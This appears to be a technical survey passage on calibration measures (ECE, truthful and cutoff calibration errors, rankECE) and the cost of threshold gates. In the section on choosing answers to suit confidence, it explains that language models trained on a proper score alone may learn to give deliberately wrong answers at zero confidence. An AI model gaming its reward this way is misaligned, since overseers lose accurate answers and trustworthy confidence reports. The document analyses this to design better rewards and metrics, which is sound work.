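Binning is the usual remedy, and it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, spread n true probabilities evenly from 0 to 1 and sort the reports into m bins. The honest forecaster has about n/m cases in each bin, so the frequency in a bin differs from its true value by an amount of order √(m/n). The constant forecaster has all n cases in one bin and an error of order √(1/n). With 1,000 cases and ten bins, the expected error is about 0.032 for the honest forecaster and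 0.010 for the constant one. With 100 bins, the honest forecaster's error rises to about 0.10, while the constant forecaster's doesn't change.

Expected ECE can also be lower for reports that make a gate perform worse. Suppose a developer corrects Model C's reports to its true accuracies, 0.99 on 60% of cases and 0.765 on the rest. At the threshold of 0.95, the gate cost stays at 0.026. On a test of 1,000 cases, the expected ECE is 0.0087, all of it from sampling noise. If the developer instead reported 0.90 on every case, the expected ECE would fall to 0.0076, but the gate would never act and the gate cost would rise to 0.050.

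### Removing the reward for pooling

Hartline and colleagues repair the measure in two steps. The first is to square the gaps. A bin that holds b of the n cases then adds

(b/n) × (average gap in the bin)² = (1/(nb)) × (Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ))²

where the sum runs over the cases in the bin. Let qᵢ be the true probability for case i. If the outcomes are independent of one another,

expected value of (Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ))² = (Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ))² + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

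This is the algebra of the Brier score applied to a sum instead of a single case. The first term on the right is a bias, and honest reports make it zero. The second is the variance of the number of positive outcomes in the bin, which equals the sum of the outcomes' variances because the outcomes are independent. If the tester fixed the bins in advance, say by the order of the cases, honest reports would minimize the total.

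But the reports determine which bin each case falls into, and dividing by b makes this worth exploiting. After the division, a bin of honest reports adds the average of q(1 − q) in that bin, divided by n, whether it holds five cases or five hundred. Filling ten bins therefore costs about ten times as much as filling one. So the second step is to stop dividing by bin size and divide everything by n²:

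repaired error = (1/n²) Σ over bins (Σ in bin (pᵢ − yᵢ))²

Its expected value is

(1/n²) Σ over bins (Σ in bin (pᵢ − qᵢ))² + (1/n²) Σ over all cases qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The last term stays the same however the reports divide the cases among bins. Honest reports make the other term zero, and false reports can't make it lower. The bins may depend on the reports in any way, or be random, as long as they don't depend on the outcomes. Lu and colleagues extend the proof to predictions over many classes. If every bin holds the same number of cases, b is constant, so squaring is enough.

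The repair brings calibration error closer to a proper score. Hartline and colleagues show that when a model is calibrated and the test cases are a random sample, the expected repaired error equals the Brier score divided by n. This is 0.078/n for the corrected Model C and 0.090/n for Model A, which reverses their order under ECE. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that, among calibrated models, a more informative one never has a higher expected error under a truthful measure. They use the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one model is at least as informative as another if someone who saw only the first model's reports could simulate the second's.

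### The averaged two-bin error

Truthfulness alone is easy to get. Putting all the cases in one bin gives a truthful measure, but on a large test it is close to zero for any model whose average confidence equals its accuracy. The measure that Hartline and colleagues propose, the averaged two-bin calibration error, uses two bins and moves the boundary between them:

1. Choose a cut between 0 and 1, and separate the cases with confidence below the cut from those at or above it.
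2. In each of the two bins, add up confidence minus outcome over the cases, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result evenly over all cuts from 0 to 1.

On a very large test, the original Model C overstates its accuracy by 0.035 on 40% of cases and understates it by 0.02 on the other 60%. A cut between 0.80 and 0.97 puts the two groups in separate bins. Weighting each group's gap by its share of cases, then squaring and adding, gives an error of 0.014² + 0.012² = 0.00034. Any other cut puts both groups in one bin, where the gaps nearly cancel and the error is 0.002² = 0.000004. The average over cuts is 0.17 × 0.00034 + 0.83 × 0.000004, or about 0.00006. Model B has only one gap, which nothing cancels, so its error is 0.018² = 0.00032 at every cut.

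Hartline and colleagues prove that this measure is truthful, complete and sound. When the test cases are a random sample, it is also strictly truthful, which means that only the true probabilities reach the minimum. The measure is also continuous. Moving the reports by an average of δ changes it by at most 6δ, whereas ECE can jump when a tiny shift splits up a group of identical reports. Estimating the measure to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, and computing it takes little longer than sorting them.

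The measure can also test for miscalibration. A calibrated model's averaged two-bin error is at most 1/n with probability at least 3/4. The test can detect a miscalibrated model if its reports would have to move, on average, by more than some constant times 1/√n to become calibrated, and no test can improve on that rate.

Even so, a good score on the measure doesn't guarantee a good gate. Unlike ECE, the measure ranks C above B, and on a small test C comes first because the variance term favours it. As the test grows, that term shrinks as 1/n and Model A's error tends to zero, but C's bias of 0.00006 remains, so A comes first again above about 190 cases. Truthfulness, like propriety, is a guarantee only about forecasters who know the true probabilities. Lu and colleagues likewise limit their ranking results to nearly calibrated models, and they name post-trained language models as a case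 where the results may fail.

### When outcomes arrive one at a time

These proofs assume that the forecaster makes every report before learning any outcome. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next report has more ways to lower the calibration error. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with repeated blocks of three events, which are a fair coin toss scored 0 or 1, an event that never happens and an event that always does. The honest reports are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the share of 1s among the tosses will usually differ from one half by a few percentage points, so honest reporting has an expected ECE of about 0.013.

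A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the toss. If the toss comes up 1, the forecaster reports 0.5 for the impossible event too, and if it comes up 0, the forecaster reports 0.5 for the certain event. Every block then contains two reports of 0.5, one followed by a 1 and the other by a 0, so ECE is exactly zero. This requires the forecaster to report a probability it knows is wrong in every block, which doubles the Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

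Haghtalab and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to compute a smoothed calibration error on a random subset of the events and average over all subsets, so the forecaster can't tell which past misses need to be balanced. Honest reporting then has an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no complete and sound measure can remedy the problem fully. On every long enough sequence, there are some true probabilities for which a strategic forecaster beats the honest one, even if the events are independent. They credit Dewasurendra with independently reaching related results.

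The idea is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of events. Let n fair tosses come first, followed by n events that are certain to happen. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, every toss comes up 0. An honest forecaster's record then contains n reports of 0.5 with no positive outcomes, so it looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain events, the record becomes 2n reports of 0.5 with n positive outcomes, which looks perfectly calibrated. The forecaster reports honestly in every other case, so this strategy has a lower expected error than always being honest. For measures that do depend on order, the proof changes a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, event by event, until it finds a step at which the expected error rises. At that step, the forecaster can lower the expected error by misreporting.

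The gain from misreporting can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues construct complete and sound measures under which honest reporting is worse than the best strategy by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the sequence grows. The theorem applies to a system that adjusts its confidence as its record accumulates, such as a deployed gate whose operator feeds the outcomes back. It does not apply to an ordinary test set, where the classifier gives all its answers before anyone marks them.

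### Choosing an answer to suit the confidence

So far the forecaster has had no control over which event is scored. For a gate, the event is "the model's answer is right", and the model chooses the answer. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports q as its confidence, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.24 if it gives that answer. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports a confidence of 0, its Brier score and ECE are both 0, the best possible values.

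*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a four-choice benchmark, uses the Brier score on correctness and describes it as aligning incentives with honest reporting. That is true once the answer is fixed. The benchmark's baseline model guesses at random, states a confidence of 25% and scores 0.1875. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24, which is worse than guessing. A model that is always wrong and always reports a confidence of 0 has a Brier score of 0, but it never acts, so its gate cost is 0.050. Model C has a worse Brier score, 0.079, but a lower gate cost, 0.026.

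A truthful calibration error alone doesn't prevent a model from lowering its expected error by misreporting its probabilities. Lu and colleagues give a counterexample with ten classes, three of which have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An honest model predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.5, and its expected error is 0.25/n. Another model reports 0.1 for all ten classes, and the tie-breaking rule selects the class whose true probability is 0.1. Its confidence in that class is therefore accurate, and its expected error is only 0.09/n.

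Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that language models trained on a proper score alone may learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. They prove that rewarding correctness as well removes the incentive. In terms of a penalty, with y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

penalty = (1 − y) + (p − y)²

expected penalty = (1 − q) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)² = 1 − q² + (p − q)²

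For any answer, the best confidence is p = q. The expected penalty is then 1 − q², which falls as q rises, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty, minus a constant, as a strictly proper loss for an answer and its confidence together.

The table gives expected penalties for honest confidences.

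| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus error rate | Log score plus error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.938 | 1.312 |
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.640 | 1.073 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.190 | 0.425 |

Only the third column decreases all the way down. With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer still has a lower expected penalty than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. No fixed weight on the error rate prevents this, because the log score's expected penalty rises too steeply near q = 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score.

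When a penalty combines the Brier score with the error rate, the error rate needs at least as much weight as the Brier score, or a worse answer can receive a lower penalty. Suppose the Brier score has weight 1, the error rate has weight w, and an answer has probability q of being correct. The expected penalty for reporting q honestly is (1 − q)(w + q), whose slope is 1 − w − 2q. If w is below 1, the slope is positive near q = 0, so on the hardest questions the worse answer has the lower expected penalty. At w = 0.5, a deliberately wrong answer has a lower expected penalty than any answer with less than an even chance of being correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that rewards that meet this condition, with the Brier term weighted no more than correctness, penalize overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

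A reward can have the right optimum and still be awkward to train on. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, criticizes the combined reward for allowing "safe failure". At a confidence of 0, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, so a model stuck at zero confidence gains nothing from answering correctly. The study tries a weight of one third on the Brier term, and a different reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

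Lu and colleagues apply the same correction to their calibration error, on a much smaller scale:

corrected error = (1/n²) Σ over bins (Σ in bin (pᵢ − yᵢ))² + (1/n)(1 − accuracy)

In the expected value, each case's variance q(1 − q) is now added to 1 − q, which gives 1 − q², as before. In the ten-class example, the honest model now has the lower expected error, at 0.75/n compared with 0.99/n for the other model. Lu and colleagues prove that the corrected error is truthful for any binning that does not depend on the outcomes. The correction is at most 1/n, so it becomes negligible on large tests and the measure remains complete and sound, given suitable bins with equal numbers of cases.

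The correction is too small to keep a useless model from getting a low calibration error. On 10,000 cases, a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence has a corrected error of 0.0001, while Model C's is about 0.00036 if its two groups have separate bins. The Brier score plus the error rate is much worse for the useless model, at 1, than for C, at 0.179. Gate cost doesn't reward a worse answer either. If the model acts, the expected cost is 1 − q, which is lowest for the best answer, and if it abstains, the cost is the same whatever the answer.

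### Who can respond to the incentive

These incentives matter most plainly in training, because the optimizer moves towards whatever lowers the penalty. They also affect tuning, on a smaller scale. A developer who tries several recalibration methods and keeps the one with the lowest ECE will tend to keep methods that merge confidences into fewer values, even without intending to. The same bias affects buyers who compare finished models by ECE, which, as Lu and colleagues point out, can favour a less informative model simply because its probabilities are coarser.

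A developer seeking approval may merge confidences on purpose. Suppose a model is right on 99% of one half of its cases and 93% of the other half, and reports those confidences. At a threshold of 0.95, the gate acts on the first half only, and the gate cost is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.030. If the developer reports 0.96 for everything, the gate acts on every case and the gate cost rises to 0.040. Yet the new reports are calibrated, coverage has doubled, and the accepted-case error rate is 4%, below the 5% at which acting stops being worthwhile. With ten bins of equal width, both sets of reports fall entirely in the top bin and have almost the same expected ECE. The Brier score is only slightly better for the honest reports, at 0.0375 compared with 0.0384.

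Incentives matter less when an auditor tests a fixed model whose developer set its answers and confidences without regard to the score. The auditor then has to worry mainly about sampling noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model will show an ECE of order √(m/n) with m bins and n test examples. The auditor can simulate outcomes from the model's own confidences to estimate the ECE expected from noise alone, and compare the measured ECE with that.

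## What is proved about calibration error and the cost of decisions at a threshold

The theoretical case for ECE rests on a bound proved in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025). When someone chooses between two actions by comparing a confidence with a threshold, miscalibration raises the expected cost by at most the true ECE, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on unlimited data, without bins. The bound holds at every threshold, so it applies even if an operator's costs were unknown when the model was tested.

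### The ECE bound

The bound compares a gate with the best re-mapping of the same scores. A re-mapping replaces each reported confidence with another number before the gate applies its threshold. It can change which confidences lead to action, but it adds no information about individual cases. The loss in the proof is the excess gate cost from the theory of proper scores. The gate cost is higher than this loss by *a* for each wrong answer, whatever the gate does, so the difference between two gates is the same under either measure.

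Let c be the threshold and v the true accuracy of the cases that share a confidence p.

1. The gate sees only the confidence, so it has to treat all cases with the same p alike. Acting on them costs 1 − v on average and abstaining costs 1 − c, so the best re-mapping leads to action when v is at least c.
2. The gate as it stands acts when p is at least c. If p and v are on the same side of c, both gates do the same thing and there is no extra cost.
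3. If c lies between p and v, the gate as it stands makes the wrong choice, at an extra cost of |v − c|. This is no more than |v − p|, because c is between the two.
4. Averaged over all cases, the extra cost is at most the average of |v − p|, which is the true ECE.

For Model B at a threshold of 0.95, the extra cost is 0.006, the amount recalibration would save, and the bound is 0.018. At a threshold of 0.97, where an abstention costs 0.03, B's gate would still act on the 60% of cases where B's confidence is 0.97. Its cost would be 0.048, compared with 0.030 for never acting. The extra cost is then 0.018, equal to B's ECE, so no smaller multiple of ECE would be a valid bound.

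Never acting is equivalent to re-mapping every confidence to 0, so a gate's cost is at most a plus the true ECE. How reassuring this bound is depends on a. An ECE of 0.018 is small compared with the cost of an error, but it is more than a third of the cost of an abstention when a is 0.05.

The calibration term of the Brier score gives a comparable bound, because the square root of the average squared gap is never smaller than the average gap. For B this root is 0.023. The full Brier score gives a much weaker bound because it also includes the uncertainty of the outcomes. For B that bound is √0.0881, or about 0.30, which is six times the cost of never acting.

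Low calibration error also helps the operator predict costs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists two benefits of perfect calibration, "no regrets" and "no surprises". The bound above is an approximate version of "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the cost the operator calculates from the reports matches the actual cost. B's reports imply an error rate of 3% on accepted cases and a gate cost of 0.038, but the true figures are 6% and 0.056. For any model, the difference between the implied and actual gate cost is at most the true ECE. For B the difference is 0.018, which again equals its true ECE.

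### What the bound leaves out

The bound holds even for Model A, which never acts at a threshold of 0.95, because re-mapping a single number could not lower its cost. Model C has the weaker guarantee, 0.026, but its gate costs 0.024 less than A's. The bound concerns how well a gate uses its scores, but a buyer choosing between models needs to know how useful those scores are.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) note another limit in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*: calibration is an average over the whole population. Suppose a tenth of the cases with confidence 0.97 come from one clinic, where the model is right 79% of the time, and it is right on 99% of the rest. Overall accuracy at that confidence is exactly 0.97, so these cases add nothing to ECE. The gate acts on all of them and is wrong on 21% of the clinic's cases. Re-mapping can't help because it doesn't take into account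 where a case came from. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires calibration within each of a chosen list of groups.

### Why nobody can certify the true ECE of continuous confidences

The bound is less useful for a model whose confidence varies continuously, because testers can't measure the quantity in the bound without further assumptions, however many cases they collect.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in one scenario. In a second scenario, its cases come from an enormous fixed pool, each case has a different confidence, and a single weighted coin toss has already settled whether the model's answer to each case is right. A case with confidence 0.9 had a 90% chance of being settled as right. Accuracy at any exact confidence in the pool is therefore either 0 or 1, and the average gap between accuracy and a confidence of p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at 0.9 and 0.50 at 0.5.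 But if the pool is large enough that a sample rarely includes the same case twice, the sample looks just like one from the first scenario, so no calculation on it can distinguish an ECE of zero from a large one.

The second world seems implausible, but ruling it out requires assuming that accuracy changes reasonably smoothly with confidence, which test data alone can't establish. For the squared version of ECE, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that if a model can report every value in some interval around p, then every estimation method has some population on which its average estimate is wrong by at least p(1 − p)/2. This bound is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

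Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas had already proved in 2020 that no recalibration method that always maps different confidences to different values can guarantee, for every population, that ECE tends to zero as data accumulate. Rossellini and colleagues sharpened this for finite samples with an argument based on a pool like the one above. Suppose a procedure learns from n cases and guarantees a low ECE for every population. Then, provided the outcomes are genuinely uncertain, it must usually produce a model whose reports fall almost entirely on at most n² distinct values. Ordinary logistic regression therefore cannot give this guarantee, and neither can Platt scaling, a common recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores.

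The theorem leaves one option, which is to make the deployed model report only a few distinct values. With 20 possible confidences and 10,000 test cases, most values would have hundreds of cases, enough to estimate accuracy at each. But the gate must then use the rounded values too, because binning the scores only for the test loses the guarantee. For example, a Model E might report 0.96 on half its cases, where its accuracy is 0.92, and 0.94 on the other half, where its accuracy is 0.98. With ten equal bins, all its cases fall in the top bin, where confidence and accuracy both average 0.95, so its binned ECE is zero before any sampling error. At a threshold of 0.95, its gate acts only on the less accurate half, and the resulting cost is 0.065, higher than the cost of never acting. The true ECE is 0.040 and the extra cost over the best re-mapping is 0.030, so the bound holds for the true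 ECE but not for the binned one.

### Distance from calibration

In 2023, Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed instead to measure the average absolute difference between a model's reports and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. Testers can estimate this distance from calibration for any population, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Unlike ECE, this distance changes little when the reports change little.

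Rossellini and colleagues show with a small example that a small distance from calibration does not guarantee a low cost at a threshold. A model is right on 75% of cases and reports 0.75 on all of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If its reports become very slightly lower on every right answer and very slightly higher on every wrong one, its distance from calibration is at most the size of the change, which can be arbitrarily small. But at a threshold of 0.75, the gate then acts on all the wrong answers and abstains on all the right ones. A wrong action costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.25, so the gate cost is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375. Never acting would cost 0.25, and the best re-mapping, which reverses the two groups, would cost 0.0625. The extra cost relative to that re-mapping is 0.375, and the ECE is just above 0.375.

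Any measure that is zero for calibrated models and barely reacts to tiny changes in the reports has the same fault. A gate switches abruptly at its threshold, so a tiny change in the reports can change the cost a great deal. Gopalan and Hu list four properties people might want in a measure of approximate calibration: useful guarantees for decisions, efficient estimation, robustness to small changes, and an extension beyond two classes. They write that ECE has only the first and that no known measure has all four.

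In a simulation, Rossellini and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to samples of 500 cases and used a decision threshold of 0.35. A logistic curve fitted some of the simulated populations well and others badly. Over 100 runs, low ECE was accompanied by low extra cost, as the theorem requires, while the relation between distance from calibration and extra cost was noisy and sometimes negligible. They computed these values from the known true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have.

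### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues' own proposal keeps the sharp threshold and gives up some of ECE's detail:

cutoff calibration error = largest value, over all intervals I of confidence, of |average over all cases of (y − p), counting only cases with p in I|

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and cases outside the interval count as zero. Each interval's value is therefore the net gap between confidence and accuracy within it, multiplied by its share of cases. The measure is the largest of these values, and it is never larger than the true ECE.

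| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ECE | 0 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| ECE in ten equal bins | 0 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Gate cost at 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| Extra cost over the best re-mapping | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Extra cost over the best threshold | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.015 |

C's two gaps have opposite signs, so the worst interval contains only one of them. C therefore ranks ahead of B, but model A still ranks first.

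A gate's extra cost, compared with the best monotone re-mapping of its confidences, is provably at most twice the cutoff calibration error. A monotone re-mapping either preserves the order of all the confidences or reverses it. Rossellini and colleagues justify considering only these re-mappings by noting that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. An order-preserving re-mapping only moves the gate's threshold. The old and new thresholds then disagree on a single interval of confidences, so the extra cost is at most the cutoff calibration error itself. The factor of two is needed for reversals, as in the nudged 0.75 model, whose cutoff calibration error is just above 0.1875, half its extra cost.

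Testers can estimate this measure but not ECE because the two allow different weights. Both are calculated by giving each confidence p a weight between −1 and 1, multiplying it by y − p, taking the average, and choosing the allowed weights that make the result largest. Gopalan and Hu show that the result is ECE if any weights are allowed, since the best choice is 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. On a finite sample with no repeated confidences, such weights can fit every individual outcome, so the result is mostly noise. Weights that change only gradually with confidence avoid this and give a smoothed error closely related to distance from calibration, but they can't follow the jump at a threshold. This measure uses intervals, which can jump at a threshold but are too simple to fit individual outcomes.

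With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error measured on n cases is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of its true value, for any population. By this formula, a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 5 million cases, and 10,000 cases give a margin of 0.22. The measured error would usually be much closer to the true value than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Rossellini and colleagues also describe a procedure with a guaranteed result. It trains a model on half the data, measures its cutoff calibration error on the other half, and replaces the model with a constant if the error is too high. The guarantee holds either way, but the replacement is another Model A. Recalibration is a better remedy. Isotonic regression, which fits the best order-preserving mapping of the scores, brings the cutoff calibration error towards zero at a rate of 1/√n for every population. Platt scaling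 has no such guarantee, because the true relation between scores and accuracy may not follow the curve it fits, and some error can then remain even with unlimited data.

### Calibration decision loss

In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) define the calibration decision loss as the largest improvement in payoff that perfect recalibration could bring, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The decision may have more than two options, such as acting, asking a colleague and referring to a specialist.

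They prove that it lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE. It is often far below ECE, because a gap between the forecast and the true frequency adds loss only when the threshold falls between them. In their example, half the forecasts are 0.4 where the true frequency is 0.2, and half are 0.6 where it is 0.8. ECE is 0.2, but the loss at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. At a threshold just above 0.6, a gate would abstain on the cases forecast at 0.6 even though their accuracy is 0.8, which adds almost 0.1 to the loss.

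The difference between ECE and the extra gate cost grows when there are many distinct confidence values. Suppose 10,000 cases are spread evenly over 100 confidence values, and each value is wrong by 0.1, so ECE is 0.1. At any one threshold, only the values within 0.1 of it can lead to a wrong choice. These values cover about a fifth of the cases, and the wrong choices cost about 0.05 on average. The extra gate cost is therefore at most about 0.01, a tenth of ECE.

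Hu and Wu also define the loss for a single threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, this loss is the extra gate cost divided by 0.95, which is 0.0063 for B. They prove that the calibration decision loss, which covers every possible decision, is at most twice the largest single-threshold loss.

In 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a weaker standard in the same family, the U-calibration error. It is the most that any decision-maker could have gained by ignoring the model's reports and taking the same action every time. A miscalibrated model can still have a U-calibration error of zero, for example if it reports 1/4 for events that never happen and 3/4 for events that always do. A gate's fixed actions are never acting and always acting, though, and an operator will want to beat both. B fails to do so at a threshold of 0.95.

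The calibration decision loss is no easier to estimate than ECE. ECE is at most the square root of this loss, so showing that the loss is small would also show that ECE is small. Fixing one threshold doesn't make estimation easier, because in the pool of settled outcomes the best re-mapping of confidences separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and a sample doesn't reveal this.

Gopalan and colleagues worked out which restrictions on re-mappings solve the problem. A restriction works if it keeps the set of accepted confidences simple enough. Requiring the re-mapping to be monotone does this, and so does requiring the gate to act in at most a fixed number of separate bands. Limiting the slope does not, which is surprising because weights with a limited slope give the smoothed error that testers can estimate. But a re-mapping with a gentle slope can still cross the threshold any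 number of times, in tiny steps, and so sort individual cases into "act" and "abstain". For monotone re-mappings, Gopalan and colleagues restate the bound of twice the cutoff calibration error.

### The ranking-based measure

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, published in September 2026, estimates the squared version of ECE without bins. The tester sorts the cases by confidence, multiplies each case's y − p by that of the next case, adds up the products and divides by n. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so they usually have almost the same calibration gap r. Each y − p is r plus random noise, and the noise is independent between neighbours, so the product averages about r².

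The measure's expected value is never above the squared ECE, and with four or more test cases it is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. It is below the squared ECE by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. If the gap changes sign many times between neighbouring test cases, the measure can fail to detect it at all. The impossibility result implies that some failure of this kind is unavoidable.

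Chatterjee and Barber prove a decision bound as well. Compared with the best re-mapping made up of M monotone pieces, the extra cost at any threshold is at most

√(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n)

The square root makes this bound weak for small errors. With 10,000 cases and M = 1, a rankECE of exactly zero would still allow an extra cost of 0.04, which is most of the cost of an abstention at a threshold of 0.95. Uncertainty in the estimate adds to that. A tester who measured zero and relied on the published inequalities at 95% confidence would need about 930 million cases to limit the extra cost to 0.01 using rankECE, and about 20 million using the cutoff calibration error. rankECE has good theoretical support as an estimate of ECE for models whose gap varies smoothly, but it gives a weaker guarantee about decisions than the cutoff calibration error does.

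### What a gate with one known threshold needs

All these measures guard against decisions that the operator of a single gate will never make. At a threshold c, the gate cost splits exactly into two parts:

gate cost = cost implied by the reports + average over all cases of (p − y), counting only cases with p ≥ c

For B, this is 0.038 + 0.018 = 0.056. For C, which is underconfident above the threshold, it is 0.038 − 0.012 = 0.026. The cost of this gate depends on calibration error only through the net gap on the interval from c to 1. Gaps below the threshold and gaps that cancel above it don't change this cost, though they may mean that another threshold would have a lower one.

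The operator can measure that net gap, or the gate cost itself, as an average over test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound, about 18,400 cases are enough to estimate the gate cost to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, compared with 5 million for the cutoff calibration error. Much of that difference comes from loose constants in the cutoff theorem, but testing every interval at once will always need more data than testing one. Trying a few other thresholds on the same cases would show whether any of them has a lower gate cost.

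When a vendor sells one model to many operators, the operators' thresholds differ and may be unknown. Of the measures here, cutoff calibration error suits the vendor best, because it bounds what any operator could save by moving the threshold and testers can estimate it for any population. The vendor would still have to publish a proper score or a set of gate costs with it, because Model A would get a perfect result on cutoff calibration error.

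## Simulations and re-analyses of how binning changes the measured error

A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, but its measured ECE on a finite test set will almost never be zero. Suppose such a model is right on 90% of cases, with every confidence close to 0.90, and a tester sorts 1,000 cases into 15 bins of equal size. Each bin holds about 67 cases, so its observed accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/67), or 0.037. The average absolute error is about 0.8 of the standard error, so the expected measured ECE is about 0.03 from sampling noise alone. That is more than the true ECE of Model C (0.026) or Model B (0.018).

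The noise also distorts comparisons, because it doesn't add the same amount to every model's measured error. Any random error enlarges the measured gap in a bin whose true gap is zero, but is about as likely to shrink a large gap as to enlarge it. A model that is also right on 90% of cases, but overconfident by 0.05 in all 15 bins, has an expected measured ECE of 0.053. The expected measured difference between this model and the perfectly calibrated one is therefore 0.024, when the true difference is 0.05.

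### Errors that cancel within a bin

Noise makes ECE too high, but binning can also make it too low. Suppose that half the cases in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have a confidence of 0.99, the other half have 0.91, and the model is right on 95% of each half. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin shows no error, although every confidence is off by 0.04. A gate at 0.98 lets the model act on the 0.99 half, where it is wrong 5% of the time, although acting is worthwhile only when the error rate is below 2%. If these were all the cases, the gate cost would be 0.035, against 0.020 for never acting.

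*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A model answers 450 cases with a confidence of 0.52 and gets them all wrong, and answers 550 with a confidence of 0.58 and gets them all right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 cases share a bin and the ECE is 0.003. With 20 bins, a boundary at 0.55 separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.465. Abstaining below 0.55 would reject every wrong answer and keep every right one, so neither ECE is a good measure of how useful the model's confidence is for abstention.

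Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can make calibration error look smaller but never larger. They also showed that for any set of bins, some population has a binned error of zero and a true root-mean-square error of at least 0.49. To see how much binning lowered the measured error in practice, they recalibrated an ImageNet image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02. They concluded from the results with more bins that the true error was at least twice that.

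The usual equal-width bins are too coarse to separate the confidence thresholds that many abstention gates use. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most cases fall in the top bin. With 15 bins, that bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains the thresholds 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99.

Narrower bins would reveal more of the errors that cancel out within a bin, but each bin would hold fewer cases and be noisier. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out this trade-off for models that predict the full distribution of a continuous quantity. In one example, the miscalibration swings between too high and too low 50 times across the scale, and the tester has 5,000 cases. A few wide bins average the swings away. With more than 303 bins, even the best test can't keep the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates to 10%. If the swings were half as large, the same formula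 would give a limit of 18 bins, which is too few to show 50 swings, so no number of bins would work.

Chatterjee and Barber show that the noise in the squared version of binned ECE fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. They cite Futami and Fujisawa's recommendation to increase the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so a tester with eight times as many cases would use twice as many bins.

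### Tests against a known true error

The true calibration error is unknown on real data, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, built simulated models based on ten real image classifiers. The classifiers covered four network designs and three image data sets. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. The two curves define a simulated model whose true error can be calculated. They drew 1,000 simulated test sets at each sample size and compared the average measured error with the true error, both defined by the root-mean-square version of ECE.

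The standard method, with 15 equal-width bins, was substantially biased, most of all for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases consistently did better. The best number of bins depended on the sample size, the spread of confidences and the true accuracy curve, which a tester doesn't know. Roelofs and colleagues therefore proposed a "sweep" that chooses the number from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as no bin has lower accuracy than the bin with the next lower confidence.

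They also tested whether a better estimate of the error leads to a better choice among three recalibration methods. For each of the ten classifiers, they compared which method had the lowest error under the sweep, under standard binning, and under their best estimate of the true error. The sweep matched the best estimate on seven classifiers. Standard binning matched it on three of the ten, about as many as picking at random would, and the sweep also matched on those three.

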